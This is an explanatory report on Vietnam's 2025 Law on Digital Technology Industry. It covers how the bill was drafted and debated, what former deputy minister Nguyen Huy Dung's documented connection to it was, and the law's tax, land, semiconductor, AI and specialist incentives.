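# Nguyen Huy Dung and Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry

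## Nguyen Huy Dung's offices, statements and documented link to the law

Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry (Law No. 71/2025/QH15) sets out how the state regulates and supports makers of digital products and services. It covers semiconductors, artificial intelligence and digital assets. The National Assembly passed it on 14 June 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Nguyen Huy Dung was a deputy minister in the Ministry of Information and Communications from 2020 until the late summer of 2024. The ministry was drafting the bill during his tenure, but there is no known record of him presenting or defending it. Other officials argued for it in public. He left for a provincial post about a month before the government sent the bill to the Assembly.

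### The stages of the bill and his posts

For most Vietnamese laws, the government assigns the drafting to one ministry, which sets up a drafting committee, gives the daily work to one of its departments and asks other ministries and businesses for comments. The government then approves a text and sends it to the National Assembly under a numbered submission.

From that point legislators control the wording. A specialised committee examines the bill, in this case the Committee on Science, Technology and Environment (the "reviewing committee"). The Standing Committee, the permanent body that reviews bills before and between the Assembly's sessions, gives its opinion, and the full Assembly debates the bill. The Assembly usually debates a large bill at one session and votes on it at a later one. Between the two, the reviewing committee revises the text with the ministry and takes it back to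 the Standing Committee. A deputy minister therefore has the best chance of influencing a bill early on, inside the ministry.

The bill followed the usual procedure. On 12 August 2024 the ministry met other agencies to collect their comments, VietnamPlus reported. VIBonline (2024), a site that posts draft laws for businesses to comment on, carries version 4.0 from the same month, marked as the one sent to the government. The government's submission to the Assembly, No. 492/TTr-CP, is dated 25 September 2024, according to VIBonline's *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, which sets the government's bill beside the reviewing committee's redraft. Le Quang Huy, the committee's chairman, reported on revisions on 6 January 2025, according to VietNamNet. Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Phê duyệt Chương trình phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số*, a draft prime-ministerial decision on a development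 programme for the industry, also gives 14 June 2025 as the date of passage.

He left in the middle of this, and Phạm (2024) lists the steps in *Approving the election results of the Chairman of the People's Committee*. On 27 August 2024, the Communist Party's Secretariat made him deputy party secretary of Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi. The provincial council elected him chairman of the People's Committee, the provincial government, on 6 September. Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh approved the result on 14 September, eleven days before the bill went to the Assembly.

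| Date | The bill | Nguyen Huy Dung's post |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | Deputy Minister of Information and Communications |
| 12 August 2024 | Ministry collects comments from other agencies | |
| 27 August 2024 | | Deputy party secretary of Thai Nguyen |
| 6 September 2024 | | Elected provincial chairman |
| 25 September 2024 | Government submits the bill to the Assembly | |
| 6 January 2025 | Reviewing committee's chairman reports revisions | |
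| 14 June 2025 | Assembly passes the law | |
| Date unknown | | Full-time member of the party's Central Steering Committee |
| 1 January 2026 | Most of the law takes effect | |
| 21 May 2026 | | Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism |

When Dung joined the culture ministry, Tran, writing for VietNamNet, described him as a full-time member of the Central Steering Committee on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, a party body. No report found so far gives the date he joined the committee. He must have joined between September 2024 and May 2026, so it is unclear which job he held when the Assembly voted on the law.

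A full-time seat on the party's committee for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation would have put Dung closer to the bill than the chairmanship of Thai Nguyen did, because the Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, wanted the bill to follow Resolution 57, the Politburo's December 2024 resolution on those subjects. The seat would not by itself show that Dung was involved in the bill.

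Dung's appointment as deputy culture minister is well documented. *Mr. Nguyen Huy Dung holds the position of Deputy Minister* (Chí Long, 2026) gives the decision's number, 919/QD-TTg, and its effective date.

### His portfolio and the people who handled the bill

Dung was born in Hanoi in 1983 and trained in information technology, partly in Singapore on a full scholarship. He became a deputy minister at 37, after 13 years at the ministry. Trong Dat reported for VietNamNet that Dung had risen from specialist to director of the information security department and then director of the authority for IT application. The minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, called it a happy day for the whole industry because the ministry had long lacked a deputy minister who was an IT expert.

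Tran lists his responsibilities as deputy minister as cybersecurity, digital transformation, digital infrastructure, digital government, the digital economy and digital society. The information technology industry is not on the list, and the bill's lead drafting unit was the ministry's Department of Information and Communications Technology Industry.

VietnamPlus's report on the meeting of 12 August 2024 names Bui Hoang Phuong as the deputy minister there and does not mention Dung, who still had two weeks left in the ministry. Nguyen Khac Lich, director of the drafting department, spoke to the press on its behalf, as in Công Thương's *Doanh thu công nghiệp công nghệ số ước đạt 152 tỷ USD*, an article on the industry and the draft law. Phuong stayed on after the ministry merged into the Ministry of Science and Technology, and VJST's *Deputy Minister of Science and Technology Bui Hoang Phuong*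 (2026) shows him still in office there in August 2026.

The bill most likely fell within Phuong's responsibilities at the ministry. This inference rests on one meeting and a list of duties, and it could be wrong because Dung was responsible for the "digital economy," which overlaps with much of what the bill covers.

### The early papers and the drafting committee

No decision setting up the bill's drafting committee has been found. Such decisions normally list the members, so it would be the obvious place to look for any formal role Dung had. No early policy paper naming him has been found either. *Thúc đẩy phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số tại Việt Nam*, an article on dientuungdung.vn from the drafting period, presents the bill as the work of the ministry, which meant to build on the usable parts of the 2006 Law on Information Technology.

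This does not rule out internal work on the law. Deputy ministers comment on each other's files, and little of that reaches the public. Draft 4.0, a full text, was available before he left. It had an article on prohibited acts, from the theft of intellectual property to the unlawful collection and sharing of digital data. Colleagues could easily have asked a former head of information security for his opinion of that article, but nobody outside the ministry can say whether they did.

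There is one piece of evidence that counts a little more against a large role. When Dung did help to write laws and programmes, his official profile used to mention it. Trong Dat's article of 2020 credits him with work on the Law on Cybersecurity and its guiding documents, and calls him an adviser and editor of the national digital transformation programme. The notices of his culture appointment came out in May 2026, almost a year after the Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry. Both Tran's and the government's own list his offices and his 2023 selection as a Young Global Leader by the World Economic Forum. Neither mentions the law. (Appointment notices are short and leave out plenty, so this is suggestive at best.)

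Whatever he may have contributed also went through a heavy rewrite after he had gone. VIBonline's comparison of the two texts makes this easy to follow:

- The government's version described the bill's scope in general terms. The reviewing committee's redraft named controlled testing (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules), semiconductors, artificial intelligence and digital assets in the first article.
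- The committee added definitions of blockchain and distributed ledgers.
- It replaced the whole article on state policy, and the new one exempts companies from liability when a trial fails for objective reasons.
- It folded the closing chapter on state management into a single article near the front, which gives responsibility for the industry to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

The government's version also covered artificial intelligence, with its own definition, so the committee did not introduce the subject. But readers cannot assume that the final law uses the wording of the ministry in which Dung served.

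### Similar names and a wrong title

The government's notice of Nguyen Huy Dung's culture appointment, *New Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism appointed* (Khanh Phuong, 2026), wrongly gives his old post as "Deputy Minister of Science and Technology", which could mislead anyone tracing his link to the law. Tran places the same duties at "the former Ministry of Information and Communications", as does Phạm's 2024 article.

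According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), the Assembly approved the new structure of government on 18 February 2025, when Dung had already been in Thai Nguyen for five months. The notice therefore seems to have used the successor ministry's name for a job he held at its predecessor. Taken literally, it would place him in the ministry that handled the bill during its last months in the Assembly, but there is no evidence that he ever worked there.

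The names cause more trouble than the title. Vietnamese names put the family name first and the given name last, and English-language reports tend to shorten them to the given name, so that "Mr Dung" in an article on technology policy may be either Nguyen Huy Dung or Nguyen Chi Dung. A third official, Nguyen Manh Hung, has a name close enough to add to the confusion:

- Nguyen Huy Dung, the subject here, was the deputy minister who left for Thai Nguyen in 2024.
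- Nguyen Chi Dung was a deputy prime minister in 2025, and he spoke for the bill.
- Nguyen Manh Hung was Huy Dung's minister at Information and Communications. He then headed the Ministry of Science and Technology, and he too argued for the bill.

People's Army Newspaper listed both Nguyen Chi Dung and Nguyen Manh Hung as deputy chairmen of the government's steering committee on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. Prime Minister Le Minh Hung appointed Nguyen Huy Dung to the same committee in June 2026, so the name "Dung" is ambiguous even when a source mentions the committee. A 2025 speech on the bill by "Dung" can be safely attributed only if the source gives the speaker's middle name or office.

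### What he has said about data, AI and digital transformation

Dung's documented public views come from his years as deputy minister, and they concern data and digital government much more than industrial law.

Dung's fullest statement on AI dates from June 2023, when his ministry held a conference on open data and AI with the World Bank and the province of Thua Thien-Hue. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Vietnam chooses to go 'smart' with open data, AI* (2023) set out his thinking a week later. His argument rests on a large, young domestic market of 98.5 million people, 85 percent of them with smartphones and 79 percent with an internet connection. Dung argued that Vietnam had chosen to "go smart" with open data and AI instead of going fast, so that institutions, companies and individuals could create new value together. He predicted that on this course "Vietnam will become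 a technological country", one that draws on human knowledge and adds to it.

His view is optimistic and fairly general. He describes AI as a tool that makes shared data more useful, and the article contains nothing from him on the risks of AI, on liability or on which uses the state should restrict. The article ends with a call for a better legal environment for digital transformation, but the ministry did not attribute that call to him, and the context is data sharing. Treating his remarks as an early argument for the law would overstate them.

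Six months later, on 28 December 2023, he delivered the annual report to the National Committee for Digital Transformation. VietnamPlus' *Big steps forwards taken in national digital transformation* (2023) covered the report at length, mostly with figures. Vietnam ranked 46th of 132 economies in the Global Innovation Index, up two places from 2022. State agencies put seven national databases into operation during the year. The country had 45 data centres and 1.5 million workers in information and digital technology. About 65 percent of the 3,192 information systems under review had an approved security level.

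The plans for 2024 are closer to the subject of the later law. Dung told the committee that Vietnam had to find new sources of growth and productivity, and that the ministry would order telecommunications and digital technology companies to solve six major problems in building digital applications. The reviewing committee's redraft of the bill also includes state orders as a way to develop the industry. But the ministry commonly used this language at the time, so the overlap is weak evidence of who wrote what. In VietnamPlus's account of the report, he did not mention the draft law or AI.

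His last known relevant statements date from August 2024. A single search for remarks on AI from his time in Thai Nguyen found nothing, but it could easily have missed local coverage. No statement by him on this law or on AI risk has surfaced from his time on the party's Central Steering Committee or at the culture ministry.

His recent appointments bring him back towards technology policy. Báo Chính phủ's *Thứ trưởng Bộ VHTT&DL Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Ủy viên BCĐ* (2026) reported that the prime minister had added him on 9 June 2026 to the government's steering committee, which also oversees Project 06, the national programme for population data and electronic identity. The next day, Báo Chính phủ's *Bổ sung thành viên Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ về phát triển KHCN* (2026) announced that a second decision had made him deputy head of the committee's support team. The law had been in force for five months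 by then, so these posts could give him a role in implementing it, but not in creating it.

His latest known dealings with AI concern the arts. On 24 November 2026 he received Trần Nham (the Vietnamese form of the name), director of the AI centre at the China Academy of Art, in Hanoi. Báo Văn Hóa's *Kết nối đối tác Trung Quốc, hướng đến chuyển đổi mô hình* (2026) linked the visit to plans for the newspaper's own newsroom. The two met again the next day, and the newspaper's *Hợp tác để kiến tạo hệ sinh thái nghệ thuật số* (2026) presented that meeting as a step towards cooperation on digital art.

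## Who argued for the bill in the National Assembly, and what was disputed

Nguyen Huy Dung was already running Thai Nguyen when the bill reached the Assembly, and five other officials argued for it there. Nguyen Manh Hung, Deputy Prime Minister Le Thanh Long, Bui Hoang Phuong and Nguyen Chi Dung spoke for the government, and Le Quang Huy spoke for the reviewing committee. Their speeches indicate what each man would defend in public, but they are poor evidence of who wrote a given clause, because ministers present texts that their departments drafted and a committee chairman reports his whole committee's view.

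### The speeches in order

Hung began arguing for the bill on 8 October 2024, at a meeting of the Standing Committee. Hồng Vinh (2024), in *Digital technology law to drive economic and technology breakthroughs*, reported that Hung wanted Vietnamese companies to move gradually from assembly and outsourcing to design, production and core technology. Hung said that with the right policies, Vietnam could lead the fourth industrial revolution.

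Long took the bill to the full Assembly on 23 November. In VietNamNet's account, he repeated Hung's argument about assembly almost word for word and added that the bill would replace the provisions on the industry and its services in the 2006 Law on Information Technology. According to Nhĩ Anh (2024), in *Law to embrace digital assets, AI, and semiconductors*, Long told deputies that the Ministry of Information and Communications had proposed adding digital assets and AI, and widening "integrated circuits" to "semiconductors". He credited the ministry as a whole and named nobody. The AI part, at least, dates from Nguyen Huy Dung's time there. BMVN's *Tham luận Hội thảo lấy ý kiến góp ý dự án Luật* (2024), a law firm's comments on draft 4.0, already discusses three articles on AI.

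Le Quang Huy then gave the reviewing committee's opinion. The committee supported the bill but wanted to add ethical principles for AI, access to state data for Vietnamese companies doing AI research, "reasonable" tax incentives and a wider scheme of controlled testing. It also wanted research money for state-owned companies able to develop national priority products.

He and Phuong returned to the Standing Committee on 6 January 2025, mainly to defend the rules on digital assets. VietNamNet reported that Tran Thanh Man, the Assembly's chairman, pressed them to make the law favour AI, blockchain and semiconductors, which Vietnam was to master by 2030.

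On 9 May Nguyen Chi Dung answered the deputies' criticisms. According to VietNamNet, he said the bill had four goals: a bigger contribution to GDP, domestic companies that master core technology, modern infrastructure and a skilled workforce. Le Quang Huy presented the final revisions on 14 June, just before the vote.

### The argument for a separate law

Put together, the government's speeches make an argument with four steps:

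1. Vietnamese technology companies mostly assemble products and work as subcontractors.
2. Law and incentives can move them into design and core technology.
3. The existing law on information technology is not enough to do this.
4. Vietnam therefore needs a separate law on the digital technology industry.

There is decent evidence for the claim about assembly, though neither Hung nor Long is reported to have cited any. The ministry's own figures, which Công Thương published, put the industry's revenue for 2024 at about $152 billion and the Vietnamese share of its value at 31.8 percent. Vietnam was the world's second-largest exporter of smartphones, so it made a great many products in which most of the value was foreign. (The figures do not separate assembly from design, so they support the claim only indirectly.)

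The same figures count against the claim that the old law was not enough. The Vietnamese share had been 21.35 percent in 2019, and total revenue grew by 35.7 percent over the five years. Vietnamese value therefore doubled while the 2006 law was in force, from roughly $24 billion in 2019 to roughly $48 billion in 2024. The government could reply that this value would have grown faster under a better law, or that the growth had other causes, but either reply would need evidence.

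Vu Hai Quan, a deputy from Ho Chi Minh City, asked for a review of what the information technology industry had achieved over 20 to 30 years, and what had held it back, before the Assembly wrote new policy, according to Báo Công Thương. Long had said that the drafters had evaluated how the existing provisions worked in practice, but the reports of his speech include none of their findings.

The officials' argument depends on the claim that incentives can move companies up the chain, but they only asserted it. In the reports, none of them cited a country or company that had moved up this way. Two deputies saw the workforce as an obstacle. Quan thought the biggest bottleneck was highly skilled people, and mentioned the $2.7 billion that Google had reportedly paid to get one former employee back. Pham Dinh Thanh, who backed the law, cited the government's report on 2024 for the poor quality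 of the workforce, according to Báo Kon Tum's *Quốc hội thảo luận dự án Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*. If they were right, training would do more than tax breaks for factories to move companies up the chain.

Even someone who accepts the first three steps could prefer to amend the 2006 law. The government's version came close to an amendment in places. It repealed 15 articles of the old law and four clauses of another, and replaced the term "information technology industry" with "digital technology industry" in the rest. In 2025 deputies most readily cited Resolution 57 as the reason to pass a new law. The government had submitted the bill three months before the Politburo adopted that resolution, so the resolution may explain the urgency but cannot explain why the bill was introduced.

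### Overlap with other laws

SGGP's *Vietnam to legalize regulations on artificial intelligence* reported that several members of the Standing Committee raised this objection at the first meeting, asking how the bill related to the Law on Information Technology. Quan later also named the laws on high technology, science and technology, and electronic transactions.

Under Article 4 of the government's bill, the new law would apply where another law differed. Nguyễn Thị Thư, speaking for the American Chamber of Commerce in Vietnam (AmCham) in August 2024, argued against having one law override others, because companies would no longer know which law governed what and more of them would break the rules. She expected conflicts with the Law on Data and the decree on personal data. The reviewing committee kept the clause, but according to VIBonline's comparison, its redraft gave the new law priority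 only over laws passed before it took effect, and required any later law that departed from it to specify exactly where it did so.

This did not settle the matter, because the Assembly was considering several related bills at once. On 9 May 2025 Nguyen Van Chi, deputy head of the Assembly's economic and financial committee, pointed out that the corporate income tax bill was also written to take priority. Thanh Duy (2025) reported her example in *National Assembly delegates from Nghe An discuss the draft Law on Digital*. The digital technology bill let semiconductor companies deduct more than they had spent on factories and machinery. The tax bill allowed such extra deductions only for research and development, so a tax office could not follow both. Chi wanted all tax rules moved into the tax laws.

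Chi had the stronger argument here. In his reported reply, Nguyen Chi Dung listed tax breaks among the bill's benefits but did not say which bill would prevail. He conceded more on controlled testing, saying the government was considering whether to put the general mechanism in the planned Law on Science, Technology and Innovation.

### Whether to define digital assets

Some members wanted to leave digital assets to the government, and others wanted rules in the law. Phuong argued for acting at once because waiting had failed: the Ministry of Justice had already worked on the subject, but detailed rules had still not appeared. Nguyen Phuong Tuan, a deputy from Kien Giang, argued that the government needed a legal basis before it could write rules on trading virtual assets, and that the state should not ban things just because they are hard to manage. Tuan's point is stronger, since a ministry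 that had been slow without a law could be just as slow with one.

The committee settled on a short framework, with classification, management and the provision of services left to the government. The government's version already defined digital assets and crypto assets in four articles, and set eight tests for a digital asset, including economic value, provable ownership and independence from any physical object. The redraft cut the four articles to two, dropped the tests and described digital assets as property under the Civil Code.

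Le Quang Huy assured the Standing Committee in January that the provisions did not conflict with the Civil Code, the Law on Electronic Transactions or the Securities Law. The redraft probably dates from after that meeting, since it names the Ministry of Science and Technology throughout. It mostly supports his claim, because it excludes securities and digital forms of official currency from "virtual assets". But it does not repeat the exclusion in its definition of crypto assets, so a company share issued on a blockchain would still have been hard to classify.

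### How strong and how specific the incentives should be

Vu Hong Thanh, chairman of the Economic Committee, complained in October 2024 that the bill relied on traditional incentives even though digital technology was different. He also found its references to the Investment Law unclear, and wanted the bill itself to set out the incentives, with simple procedures.

His criticism was fair, because the government's version repeatedly promised companies benefits "under the law" on investment, tax and land, with little detail on what they would get. The redraft kept many of these references but added some figures, including a cap on direct subsidies of 10 percent of a project's total investment. Two new articles covered "strategic" digital technologies, much as Man had asked in January, and one of them let ministries and provinces order research from companies and pay a lump sum for the result.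 But every tax figure in this bill could conflict with the tax bill, so Chi's problem grew as the drafters did more to satisfy Thanh.

Deputies returned to the incentives on 24 March 2025. According to Việt Nam News' *Lawmakers push for bold digital reforms to boost Việt Nam’s tech industry* (2025), Tran Van Khai of Ha Nam said the bill offered experts no income tax relief and foreign specialists no easier long-term residence. Pham Trong Nghia of Lang Son wanted the drafters to compare its offers with those of other ASEAN countries. By 9 May, Nguyen Chi Dung had listed tax breaks for specialists, five-year visas, exemption from work permits and scholarships. These measures cover most of what Khai wanted, but the list does not show that the offers were competitive, and no reported reply includes the comparison Nghia requested.

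Khai also complained that the bill did nothing to promote open data or a data market, leaving a "gold mine" unused. Nguyen Chi Dung did not address this in his reported answer. Nguyen Huy Dung had championed open data in 2023, so its absence from the bill is another small sign that he did not shape the text.

AmCham objected to the preference for domestic products in state purchasing. Nguyễn Thị Thư said it could treat foreign companies unfairly and that agencies should choose suppliers on merit. The government and the committee saw the preference as a way to build the domestic industry. The redraft went further than the original by excusing young Vietnamese start-ups from showing past contracts or financial experience when they bid.

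### How much to allow in controlled testing

The government's version allowed trials only of products, services and business models that came from "digital convergence", meaning digital technologies combined with each other or with another industry. In November 2024 the reviewing committee asked for trials of digital technology products in general, but its redraft kept the convergence condition and dropped new business models. Khai was therefore right in March to call the scheme too narrow. He wanted it to cover every new digital product that no law yet regulated, with faster approval. In its report on the May debate, VietNamNet referred to testing "digital technology products and services", which suggests the drafters had widened the scheme by then.

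The committee did get the protection it had requested against civil, administrative and criminal liability. Its redraft added criminal liability to the exemptions for companies that follow the rules of the trial. The civil exemption covers only damage to the state, and companies still have to compensate users.

### How much to leave to decrees

Vietnamese laws often leave the details to government decrees, and this bill did so on its hardest subjects. Nguyen Chi Dung defended the approach for AI, arguing that the risks were significant, that no country had a comprehensive model to copy, and that flexible principles would let the government adjust its rules to fit practice. He made a similar case for digital assets, where each ministry would deal with its own sector.

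That is a reasonable defence for a technology that changes every few months, but companies cannot plan around a rule that nobody has written yet. The August 2024 submissions are mostly about this problem. BMVN called the definition of high-risk AI so vague that it might be unenforceable, since the draft set no threshold for the number of users or the amount of computing. The government's September version moved large systems into a separate "high-impact" category, again without thresholds.

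The government's version of the bill reserved special incentives for chip design projects that had at least 300 Vietnamese engineers and managers and helped train at least 30 engineers a year. The committee's redraft removed these numbers. It required only a suitable scale of Vietnamese staff, some training and some research, and left the details to a decree. Man told deputies in March that he wanted laws to be clear and enforceable and also to delegate more authority, two aims that often conflicted in this bill.

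### What companies asked for and what the redraft did

AmCham and BMVN commented on the bill before the government submitted it. BMVN addressed its paper to the reviewing committee and the Vietnamese chamber of commerce, for a workshop on 29 August 2024. The table compares their main requests with the committee's redraft.

| Request | Made by | The committee's redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Do not override existing laws | Nguyễn (AmCham) | Kept priority over earlier laws |
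| Choose state suppliers on merit, wherever they are based | Nguyễn (AmCham) | Kept the domestic preference and extended it |
| Put most AI duties on those who deploy a system, not its developers | Nguyễn (AmCham) | Kept the duties on both |
| List the uses that make AI high-risk, as the EU does | BMVN | Kept a general definition, with details left to a decree |
| Exempt some developers, such as those using open-source technology | BMVN | Exempted open-source developers from the developers' duties |
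| Say who must label AI products | BMVN | Gave the task to those who provide or deploy the system |
| Require approval for exports of critical technology from state companies only | BMVN | Kept it for private companies too |

The companies had more success on technical points than on those involving industrial policy. Their clearest success was the open-source exemption, which is missing from the government's September version but appears in the committee's redraft. That does not prove BMVN brought about the change, since others may have asked for it too, or the drafters could have borrowed the idea from abroad.

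### The vote and the claim to be first

The Assembly passed the law with 441 of 445 votes, according to VietnamPlus' *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted*. Le Quang Huy's report before the vote focused on a new definition of "digital technology talent", with criteria for who qualifies, and on the legal status of digital assets. The margin is weak evidence of how deputies felt about the disputes, since 442 of 445 voted for a revised law on chemicals the same day.

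The Ministry of Science and Technology then claimed that Vietnam was the first country with a standalone law on this industry, according to VGP's *Lawmakers approve Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025). The ministry's own *National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) repeated the claim two days later, and newspapers have often repeated it. Hung had been slightly more careful in October, when he placed Vietnam "at the forefront globally".

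The claim may be true in the narrow sense that no other country has a law with this title and scope. It is hard to test because it depends on what counts as a separate law on the "digital technology industry", and a Vietnamese law had regulated much of the same industry since 2006. Ministry staff have not always insisted on the claim. *Phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số* (Lê, 2025), an article by an official in the ministry's department for the industry, calls Vietnam "one of the pioneering countries".

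## The law's goals and incentives, as explained and as written

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) has 51 articles in six chapters. The opening chapter covers definitions, state policy and prohibited acts. Chapter II (Articles 13 to 35), the longest, deals with research, staff, business zones, data, incentives and state purchasing. Three short chapters cover semiconductors (Articles 36 to 40), artificial intelligence (41 to 45) and digital assets (46 to 48). The last chapter amends other laws and sets the effective dates. Articles 11, 28 and 29, on funding, investment incentives and start-ups, took effect on 1 July 2025, and the rest on 1 January 2026.

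### The four goals in the final text

The final text gives very uneven support to the four goals that Nguyen Chi Dung had listed for deputies in May 2025.

The workforce goal has the firmest rules behind it. Article 19 gives qualifying foreign specialists five-year residence cards, and Article 49 amends the personal income tax law and the Labour Code in their favour. The government decides who qualifies, but once a specialist does, these benefits do not depend on funding.

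The infrastructure goal has some binding rules. Article 21 requires the state to give budget priority to laboratories, data centres and "concentrated digital technology zones", which are business parks for the industry, but it sets no amount. The rules on the zones are more concrete. Article 22 lets a province approve an investor in a zone without a land auction or tender, and Article 51 automatically converted the existing information technology parks into such zones.

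The law's support for core technology is mostly a statement of policy. Article 4 commits the state to "gradually master digital technologies", but the tax incentives depend largely on whether a company's product is "key", not on who owns the company. Under Article 14, a product needs to meet only one of three criteria, one of which is demand abroad and export potential. A phone assembled from imported parts could meet that criterion, although the science minister's list ultimately determines which products count as key.

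The law has no binding rule for the goal of a bigger share of GDP. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Law on Digital Technology Industry expected to boost Vietnam's digital economy* projects growth at two to three times the rate of GDP, but that figure is not in any of the law's 51 articles. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins judged that the law "mainly provides a framework and policy-oriented provisions", which is about right for three of the four goals.

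### Nguyen Khac Lich's explanation

Nguyen Khac Lich, whose department drafted the bill, explained the law at a press conference on 27 June 2025. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam enacts digital industry law to become global tech hub* (2025), he called it a historic milestone towards making Vietnam a global centre for digital technology.

According to the article, projects worth more than 6 trillion dong (about $235 million) would pay 5 percent tax for 37 years, with no tax for the first six years and half the tax for the next 13. They would also pay no land rent for up to 22 years. Companies could deduct 200 percent of their research spending, and top specialists would pay no income tax for five years.

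The law itself contains only the five-year figure for specialists. The other figures depend on tax, land and investment laws, and several are upper limits. The law only encourages research and domestic design, though the article describes it as "mandating" them.

### Corporate income tax

Article 28 sorts digital companies and projects into three tiers of investment incentives and leaves the rates to the tax laws. The Assembly set them in the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Corporate Income Tax 2025* (2025), which it passed on the same day. That law took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to the whole 2025 tax year. The ordinary rate is 20 percent, and Articles 12 to 14 set these exceptions for new projects:

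| Type of project | Tax rate | Tax holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Other digital technology products | 17% for 10 years | Up to 2 years free, then half the tax for up to 4 |
| Software, key digital products and services, chips, AI data centres | 10% for 15 years | Up to 4 years free, then half the tax for up to 9 |
| Projects with special investment incentives and support | As low as 5%, for up to about 37 years | Up to 6 years free, then half the tax for up to about 13 |

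The 5 percent rate and the 37 years are the most favorable terms the prime minister may grant under Article 13. He may halve the 10 percent rate, extend the 15 years to as much as 22.5, and then add up to 15 more, as long as the total does not exceed the life of the project. Investors can ask for these terms but are not entitled to them.

Lich explained in July that large semiconductor and AI projects would need 6 trillion dong to get terms that had previously required 30 trillion, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam to offer unprecedented incentives for digital tech companies*. Another law, No. 90/2025/QH15, amended the investment law from 1 July 2025. It added incentives for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, according to KPMG's *Legal update July 2025* (2025).

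The tax law is narrower than Article 28 in places. Article 28 covers all digital technology services, but the tax law lists only "key" ones, so an ordinary IT support company outside a zone gets no special rate. Article 28 also lists the development of AI systems. The tax law doesn't, though most AI developers could probably qualify as software makers. Online games get no tax incentives because Article 18 of the tax law excludes income from them.

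Nguyen Van Chi had warned in May that both bills were written to take priority over other laws. Article 50 of the digital technology law and Article 12 of the tax law still contain such clauses. But she got most of what she wanted, because the digital technology law now leaves all company tax rates to the tax law. The extra deduction for chip factories and machinery, which she had given as her example of a conflict, is gone.

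### A worked example

This example assumes a hypothetical new software or chip project in the middle tier that makes a steady taxable profit of 100 billion dong a year (nearly $4 million) from its first year and gets the longest tax holiday. Amounts are in billions of dong.

| Year | Ordinary tax per year | Rate with incentives | Tax per year with incentives | Saved over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
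| 1 to 4 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| 5 to 13 | 20 | 5% (half of 10%) | 5 | 135 |
| 14 and 15 | 20 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 15-year total | 300 | | 65 | 235 |

The project saves 235 billion dong over 15 years, more than three quarters of its ordinary tax, and pays the full 20 billion a year from year 16. Over a third of the saving comes in the first four years. A project that starts with losses would benefit somewhat less, because the 15 years start with its first revenue, while the start of the tax holiday can be delayed for up to three years until it makes a profit.

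With the same profit, a project in the lowest tier would save 98 billion dong over ten years. A project on the most generous terms, as Lich gave them, would save 617.5 billion over 37 years, though this example is artificial because a profit of 100 billion a year on an investment of 6 trillion is a return of less than 2 percent. The biggest foreign investors may keep much less of the saving, because Vietnam has applied the 15 percent global minimum tax to large multinationals since 2024.

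### Research, land, customs and subsidies

Article 16 allows an extra deduction for research spending, and the tax law lets the government set the amount. At the 200 percent rate Lich gave, a company that spends 10 billion dong on research deducts 20 billion. The extra 10 billion saves the company 2 billion in tax at the ordinary rate, but only 0.5 billion in the half-tax years of the example and nothing in the tax-free years. The deduction is therefore worth most to companies that get no other tax break.

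The land incentives are harder to establish because the law refers to land legislation and the reports disagree. Việt Nam News reported rent-free periods of 3, 15 and 22 years for the three tiers, with a 57 percent rent cut after the 22 years. VietNamNet's June report put that cut at 75 percent. In December, VietNamNet (2025) reported that the ministry's Circular 31/2025 fully exempted projects making key products. Article 14 assigns the minister to list the key products, so the length of the exemption probably still depends on the land rules.

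Article 28 also gives priority customs treatment to companies with key, chip or AI data centre projects. According to EY (2025), an amending law added an import duty exemption for goods that directly serve the digital technology industry, including specialised machinery and spare parts. Under Circular 30/2025, chip makers may import used production equipment up to 20 years old, twice the previous limit.

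The same projects can receive direct subsidies for factories, infrastructure and machinery. The reviewing committee's redraft capped these at 10 percent of a project's total investment. The final law has no cap and lets each provincial council decide the amount and conditions, so the subsidy depends heavily on how much money the province has. Start-ups can get similar local support for training, research and buying technology. Vietnam Law Magazine mentions support of up to half their costs, but Article 29 sets no percentage.

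### State purchasing

AmCham had objected to the preference for domestic products in state purchasing. Article 31 gives preference in bidding to products that meet the science minister's rules, but does not mention nationality. The ministry added the domestic condition in Circular 34/2025. Hardware qualifies if Vietnamese companies designed it and own the brand. Software qualifies if Vietnamese people or organisations developed it, or if it is based on open-source code that Vietnamese entities own.

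This is the clearest advantage the law gives to domestic companies, and the ministry could remove it by changing a circular. Article 31 also lets agencies skip open bidding when they buy for key tasks in the national digital transformation. The article drops the redraft's concession to young start-ups.

### Specialists

Article 49 exempts the salaries of high-quality specialists from income tax for five years, starting from their first contract with a Vietnamese employer. The exemption covers pay for work in the digital technology zones, for work on projects to develop or make key products, chips and AI systems, and for training others for the industry. A specialist doing ordinary software work outside a zone would not qualify.

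The exemption applies to Vietnamese citizens as well as foreigners. Foreign specialists also get the residence cards, as do their spouses and children under 18, and under the change to the Labour Code the specialists need no work permit. Vietnamese specialists can enter the civil service without an examination. The law gives another group, "digital technology talents", internationally competitive pay and help with housing and transport, but leaves the details to the government.

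### Semiconductors

Chip companies get the middle or top tier of tax incentives. Chapter III also gives chip designers money for training, research, trial production and equipment (Article 39) and extends the incentives for chip plants to their direct suppliers of materials and components (Article 40). Circular 32/2025 lists 14 categories of semiconductor materials and 18 of equipment that qualify for support.

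The law's requirements for Vietnamese involvement are weaker than those the government first proposed, and Chapter III sets no minimum number of Vietnamese engineers for chip design projects.

Electronics makers can also get the tax incentives if they meet one of four conditions in Circular 33/2025:

- They use chips designed, made, packaged or tested in Vietnam.
- They spend at least 2 percent of their average net revenue on research and have a research department of at least ten graduates, half of them Vietnamese.
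- They own the design rights to what they make in Vietnam.
- At least 30 percent of the companies in their supply chain are Vietnamese, and they commit to transferring technology to domestic partners.

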